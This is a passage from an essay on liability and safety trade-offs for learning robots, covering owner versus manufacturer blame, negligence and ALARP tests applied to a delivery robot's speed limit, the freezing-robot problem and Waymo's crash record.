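- **Known failure modes:** praise for speed may reduce the distance from people.
- **Evaluation:** simulated halls, with and without children.
- **Update triggers:** any contact with a person, or a fall in the average passing distance.
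- **Change log:** each new policy, with its date, the reason for it and its test results.

The proposal asks for most of these kinds of information, including rejected options, but the entries are invented. Writing down the failure mode would probably have led someone to ask why praise could affect distance at all. The trigger would have alerted the company in the weeks when the robot was getting closer to people.

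Gilbert and colleagues also want the reports to serve as "design receipts" in lawsuits. In a negligence case, a dated list of known failure modes would be strong evidence of what the designers foresaw, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep the list short. An outside auditor could compare the report with the training code and the manufacturer's internal warnings, and regulators could make a missing entry count against the manufacturer. Gilbert and colleagues wrote mainly about social media, transport and power grids. A home robot's report would need a simpler version for owners, who mostly want to know how their praise changes the robot and how to undo those changes.

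### When the owner taught the bad habit

The manufacturer should be responsible for the reward, the limits on learning, the tests, the staged release and the records. The owner should decide whether learning is on and who may teach the robot, install safety updates, and respond to clear warnings. The user should not teach the robot to do what the instructions forbid, and should stop it and tell the owner if it starts behaving strangely. Owners and users don't need to understand how the policy works to carry out these duties.

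A reasonable person would not have seen any danger in the father's praising the robot for speed. The manufacturer chose to let praise reduce the distance the robot keeps from people, so it should be responsible for the result. Telling the father how praise works would do little to make him responsible, because he would still have to predict how the software would generalise from "well done". EU law supports this view, since a manufacturer can no longer avoid liability for a defect just because the robot's own software developed it after sale.

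His share of the blame should grow if he knew what was happening and could easily have stopped it. Perhaps the app displayed a warning that the robot was passing closer to people than it had last month, with an option to reset it, and he dismissed the warning three times. He would then deserve some blame, but so would the company, because its software measured the danger and let the robot continue. The software could have restored the safe distance first and asked him afterwards.

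An owner who removes the limits with unauthorised software, or deliberately teaches the robot to chase the neighbour's cat, should bear most of the responsibility. The manufacturer should still answer for its part if the limits were easy to remove by accident. If a visiting teenager teaches the robot to throw cups, responsibility depends largely on whether the owner could have restricted teaching to the family. The manufacturer is responsible for choosing to let the robot accept lessons from any voice without offering such a setting.

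A company that retrains its warehouse robots for a new job has more control than a family does. It can hire engineers, set up a test area and keep staff away until the robots pass. It should therefore take over the manufacturer's duty to test whatever it changes, while the manufacturer remains responsible for limits that retraining should not have been able to alter.

If a manufacturer copies what a robot learned in one home into the model shared by all the manufacturer's robots, it should be responsible for the effects everywhere else, because it chose to spread the behavior and could have tested it first.

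## When a loss of usefulness is justified

Speed caps, side-effect penalties and frozen policies all make a robot less useful, so someone has to decide how much usefulness is worth giving up. Courts and regulators have developed tests for making such decisions about barges, coal mines and consumer products, and these tests fit robots fairly well.

### Three tests

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), held that the barge's owner had been careless too and should bear part of the loss. By his reasoning, someone is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

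B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce P without removing it, so in practice the comparison is between B and the fall in P × L.

Many American states judge product designs by the risk-utility test, which compares a design with a reasonable alternative in much the same way and treats lost usefulness as a drawback.

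British safety law favours caution more strongly. Businesses must reduce risks to workers and the public as far as is "reasonably practicable", a phrase the Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). As the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) quotes the judgment, a business may leave out a precaution only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a precaution is not worth taking if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor".

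HSE has no algorithm for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors have started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear sites, ignores whether a company can afford the precaution. If robot regulators did the same, a start-up would have to meet the same standard as a large manufacturer.

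### A slower delivery robot

Suppose a speed limit costs a delivery robot's operator $6,000 a year in lost business, and the injury it is meant to prevent would cost $500,000. On a quiet campus, the limit cuts the yearly chance of that injury from 0.4% to 0.1%, which saves an average of $1,500 a year. On a crowded street, it cuts the chance from 2% to 0.5%, which saves an average of $7,500 a year.

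| | Quiet campus | Crowded street |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| Cost divided by harm avoided | 4 | 0.8 |
| Hand's test | Limit not required | Limit required |
| Risk-utility, with the slower robot as the alternative | Probably not required | Probably required |
| British test, factor of 2 | Not required | Required |
| British test, factor of 10 | Required | Required |

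The tests give the same result for the street. For the campus, the result of the British test depends on whether the regulator considers the risk high. If 4,000 people share the campus, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of being injured in a given year without the limit. But 1,000 such robots on similar campuses would injure about four people a year without the limit and one with it. HSE expects businesses to consider both the risk to each individual and the scale of the possible harm.

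HSE's guidance on hazardous sites, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, subtracts the operator's savings from the cost of a precaution. If slower driving saves $3,500 a year in repairs, the speed limit's net cost is $2,500, or 1.7 times the harm it avoids on the campus. A test that requires precautions costing up to twice the harm they avoid would then require the limit, although Hand's test still would not.

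A narrower restriction can change the answer more than the choice of test. Suppose the robot slows down only when people are nearby. This costs $1,000 a year and leaves the chance of injury at 0.15% on the campus and 0.75% on the street. It saves $1,250 on the campus and $6,250 on the street, so it passes Hand's test in both places. Extending the limit to empty pavements would cost another $5,000 and save only $250 more on the campus and $1,250 more on the street. Compared with the narrower limit, the general limit therefore fails Hand's test in both places, even though it passed on the street when compared with no limit. Designers should therefore look for the narrowest restriction that removes most of the risk before they accept a large loss of usefulness.

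No company knows these probabilities to a tenth of a percentage point. Fifty robots would have to work for three years without an injury to rule out a yearly chance of 2%, and for 15 years to rule out 0.4%, by the same calculation as for clean test records. A company that dislikes the limit has a reason to assume the lower figure. The British test deals with this better than Hand's because it puts the burden of proof on the business.

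### When caution causes harm

A slower robot is not always safer. A robot that stops on a narrow pavement may force a wheelchair user into the road, and a driverless car that stops at a junction may delay an ambulance. If a robot stops halfway through lifting a patient, it leaves the patient hanging in the air.

Trautman and Krause described an extreme case, the freezing robot problem, in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). It arises when a planner rules out every place that a pedestrian might reach. Someone who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 1.5 metres after one second and 4.5 metres after three. The areas that a few pedestrians could reach together cover a whole corridor, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops or swerves needlessly.

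Better prediction makes the circles smaller, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains why even perfect prediction of each person's path is not enough. In a dense crowd, every gap may be narrower than the robot. People get through because others slow down or turn a shoulder to make room for them. A planner that does not account for this will still produce a long detour or no path at all.

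Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. Their method gives each combination of paths a probability proportional to

ψ(all paths) × p₀(robot's path) × p₁(first person's path) × p₂(second person's path) × …

Each p is the probability of one path considered separately. The term ψ is near 1 if the paths stay apart and falls towards 0 if two of them nearly meet. Driving straight through a group therefore gets almost no weight. But a combination in which the robot edges forward and two people each move 20 centimetres aside may be quite probable, and the robot can act on it.

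*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a robot that predicts where it might freeze or obstruct people and steers away before it gets there. In difficult scenes from the paper's own tests, it froze over 80% less often than robots using earlier methods.

A robot that plans on cooperation relies on pedestrians to help avoid collisions. Most people won't mind stepping aside, but a toddler may not do it, and a blind person may not know that a robot is coming. The planner can assume that people will usually make room if a separate safety filter stops the robot when they don't. The robot will still freeze sometimes, but much less than if it treated everyone as an unpredictable obstacle.

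### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars offer the best evidence on whether a cautious robot can remain useful. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the longest record.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison, examined 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It sorted crashes into 11 types and compared Waymo's rates with those of human drivers, which it calculated from police reports and mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

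Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. These newer results have not been peer-reviewed. The counts below are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes, and the intervals as if the human rate were exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
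| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes in the comparison itself, such as a wrong estimate of how many injuries human drivers fail to report. Waymo's researchers increase the human drivers' injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police.

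Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided that adjustment in *Rise of the machines*, an independent preprint study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless and test cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with the 4.06 for human drivers reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

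The reduction is 68%, or between 60% and 76% if chance is the only source of error. It varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show a 90% fall in injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest in any city. The two studies count different crashes and use different human rates. Waymo's researchers adjust the human rate to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used rates for whole urban areas. Dense districts usually have more crashes, so the IIHS comparison may understate the reduction for taxis that drive mostly downtown.

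If Waymo's cars often braked without good reason, we would expect other drivers to run into them more often. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into them 40% less often than they ran into human drivers. This is good evidence that the cars' caution does not cause more collisions than it prevents. But these figures count only crashes, so they leave out much of the disruption caused by freezing, such as when a car blocks a junction without hitting anything.

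Critics point out that the human rates include drunk and distracted drivers. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat, but Waymo notes that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. A study with the insurer Swiss Re made a tougher comparison, with people who drive recent cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury claims was 90% lower than that of these drivers, close to the 92% reduction against all drivers.

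Other limits are harder to overcome. The comparisons exclude freeways, and the cities have little snow. The cars also travel only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because its cars have not driven far enough to support one. Its record is also weak evidence about other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026).

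### Waiting for a better machine

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the answer, cites RAND's finding that early release could prevent more harm.

Suppose human drivers seriously injure 100 people a year in a city. Cars that are 10% safer could replace them all now, and in ten years the cars will be 90% safer. Waiting those ten years would mean 100 more serious injuries. If experience on the road would bring the better cars five years sooner, waiting would mean 500 more.

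However, early accidents can delay a technology. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. If a crash delayed the 90% safer cars by two years, the delay would lead to 180 additional injuries, more than the 100 that early release had prevented. So the case for early release depends partly on how carefully companies manage it.

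Waymo's cars are now much more than slightly safer than human drivers, so RAND's question mostly no longer applies to them. The argument is also hard to apply to home robots. Driving injures many people, so even a small safety improvement is valuable, but few people get hurt carrying cups. A family that waits a year for a robot that reliably detects children loses some convenience and little safety, though a frail person who needs help to stand up could lose much more by waiting.

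### Benefits the manufacturer cannot charge for

A company can be too cautious if it pays for all the harm its robot does but earns only part of the benefit. Suppose the delivery robot's speed limit would avoid $4,500 of harm a year on a moderately busy road but cost $6,000, so it isn't worth having. Half of that cost is the company's lost profit, and the other half is a loss to customers who would have valued a quick delivery at more than its price. The company would still slow the robot down, because it would lose $3,000 in profit and avoid paying $4,500 for harm. For the same reason, it might withdraw a useful robot altogether, as some suppliers of implant materials withdrew from their market.

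Halving the company's liability would correct this decision, because the company would then compare $3,000 with $2,250. But pedestrians would have to bear the other half of the harm so that other people could get their dinner sooner. It would be fairer to leave liability alone and deal with the missing benefit.

Insurance helps only if the company is mainly worried about a claim that could ruin it. If the premium reflects the risk, the company still pays $4,500 to insure the faster robot and earns only $3,000 from the extra speed.

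A subsidy of $3,000 a year for the faster robot would change the decision. But a council probably wouldn't pay companies to drive faster past its residents, and every company would have a reason to exaggerate its customers' gains. Subsidies make more sense when the benefit goes to strangers, as when a driverless taxi replaces a drunk driver and other road users are safer without paying anything.

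Regulators could also weigh the full benefit and approve the faster robot. Approval might reassure a company that fears a jury will punish it for a reasonable choice. It could protect the company from punitive damages while still requiring it to compensate anyone its robot injures. Approval shouldn't end all liability, and neither should obeying Mobileye's formula for following distances.

The argument that holding manufacturers responsible makes them too cautious is weaker for most home robots than for cars. The family that buys the robot gets most of the benefit, so the manufacturer can charge for much of it. The people who may be injured without compensation, such as visitors, usually get little benefit from the robot.

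### Bystanders who never agreed

All these calculations add up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. If 12,000 customers a year each gain 50 cents from faster deliveries, the $6,000 total outweighs $4,500 of expected harm. The customers chose the service, but a pedestrian is exposed to the risk without choosing it and can avoid it only by staying off the pavement. She can object that slightly warmer meals for thousands of people cannot make up for a broken spine.

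A good objection to giving each bystander a veto is that nobody could drive, cycle or keep a large dog if every risk needed the agreement of everyone exposed to it. But it doesn't follow that a risk is acceptable whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms. Porter's test for blame requires people to consider how fairly a risk is distributed as well as how large it is.

A robot is better judged by whether it leaves bystanders safer than whatever it replaces. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. If those figures are right, even people who never take a taxi have little reason to object. A pavement robot that replaces a delivery van could reduce injuries overall but still put people on the pavement at greater risk, because it moves some of the danger there from the road.

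Compensation helps, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Many people would refuse $500,000 for a permanent injury if asked beforehand. The British test offers some protection by making a business spend more than a dollar to avoid a dollar of expected harm to others. But its factors mainly reflect how high the risk is, not whether people agreed to it. HSE's starting factor is 2 for low risks to the public but up to 3 for workers, even though workers at least accepted the job.

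For bystanders, a disproportion factor is better than Hand's test, because the people who gain from a robot's speed should have to show more than that their gain barely outweighs other people's injuries. Hand's test is adequate when the same informed adult gets the benefit and takes the risk. If the owner wants the robot to bring her cup three seconds sooner and accepts the danger to her own vase, regulators don't need to stop her.

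### Who should decide

Manufacturers shouldn't set the minimum level of safety alone, because they profit from speed and may underestimate the risk. Owners and users aren't well placed to set it for visitors either. Courts can review a decision afterwards, but they see the person who was hurt, not the thousands of people the robot served. A regulator can compare the people a robot might hurt with those it would serve before anyone is injured, and should publish its reasons.

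Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risks to workers and the public. HSE (1988) did so, which gave people outside the industry specific guidelines to dispute. A robot regulator could likewise set a maximum risk for bystanders and the disproportion factor that applies below it. Manufacturers would then choose how to meet the standard, and owners could choose stricter settings. Local councils, which know their own pavements, could decide where delivery robots may go.

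Regulators can also be too cautious, because people blame them more readily for accidents than for keeping robots out of use. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of GHSA, the association of American state highway safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting deaths caused by human drivers. Publishing the accident records of humans and robots side by side would make this double standard harder to maintain.

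To judge whether a restriction is justified, regulators need to know how much each robot works as well as how often it hurts someone. American companies must report crashes involving driverless vehicles, but not how far those vehicles drive. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 reports described only 977 separate incidents, and that about a quarter of those were not relevant crashes. They read each report individually, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow. For home robots, a useful measure of work would include hours spent near children. Companies should also report how often their robots freeze, whom they delay and how many tasks they fail to finish, or nobody will be able to tell how much usefulness a restriction takes away.

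A direct trial of the speed limit on the quiet campus would need about 4,000 robots at each speed for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference in injuries. The company could expect 16 injuries in the faster group and four in the slower one, so the trial would injure about 12 more people than keeping every robot at the slower speed. Near misses are far more common than injuries, so a trial that counted them could be much smaller and stop sooner. The regulator would first have to check that robots with more near misses also injure more people, which is another reason to collect both figures from every company.
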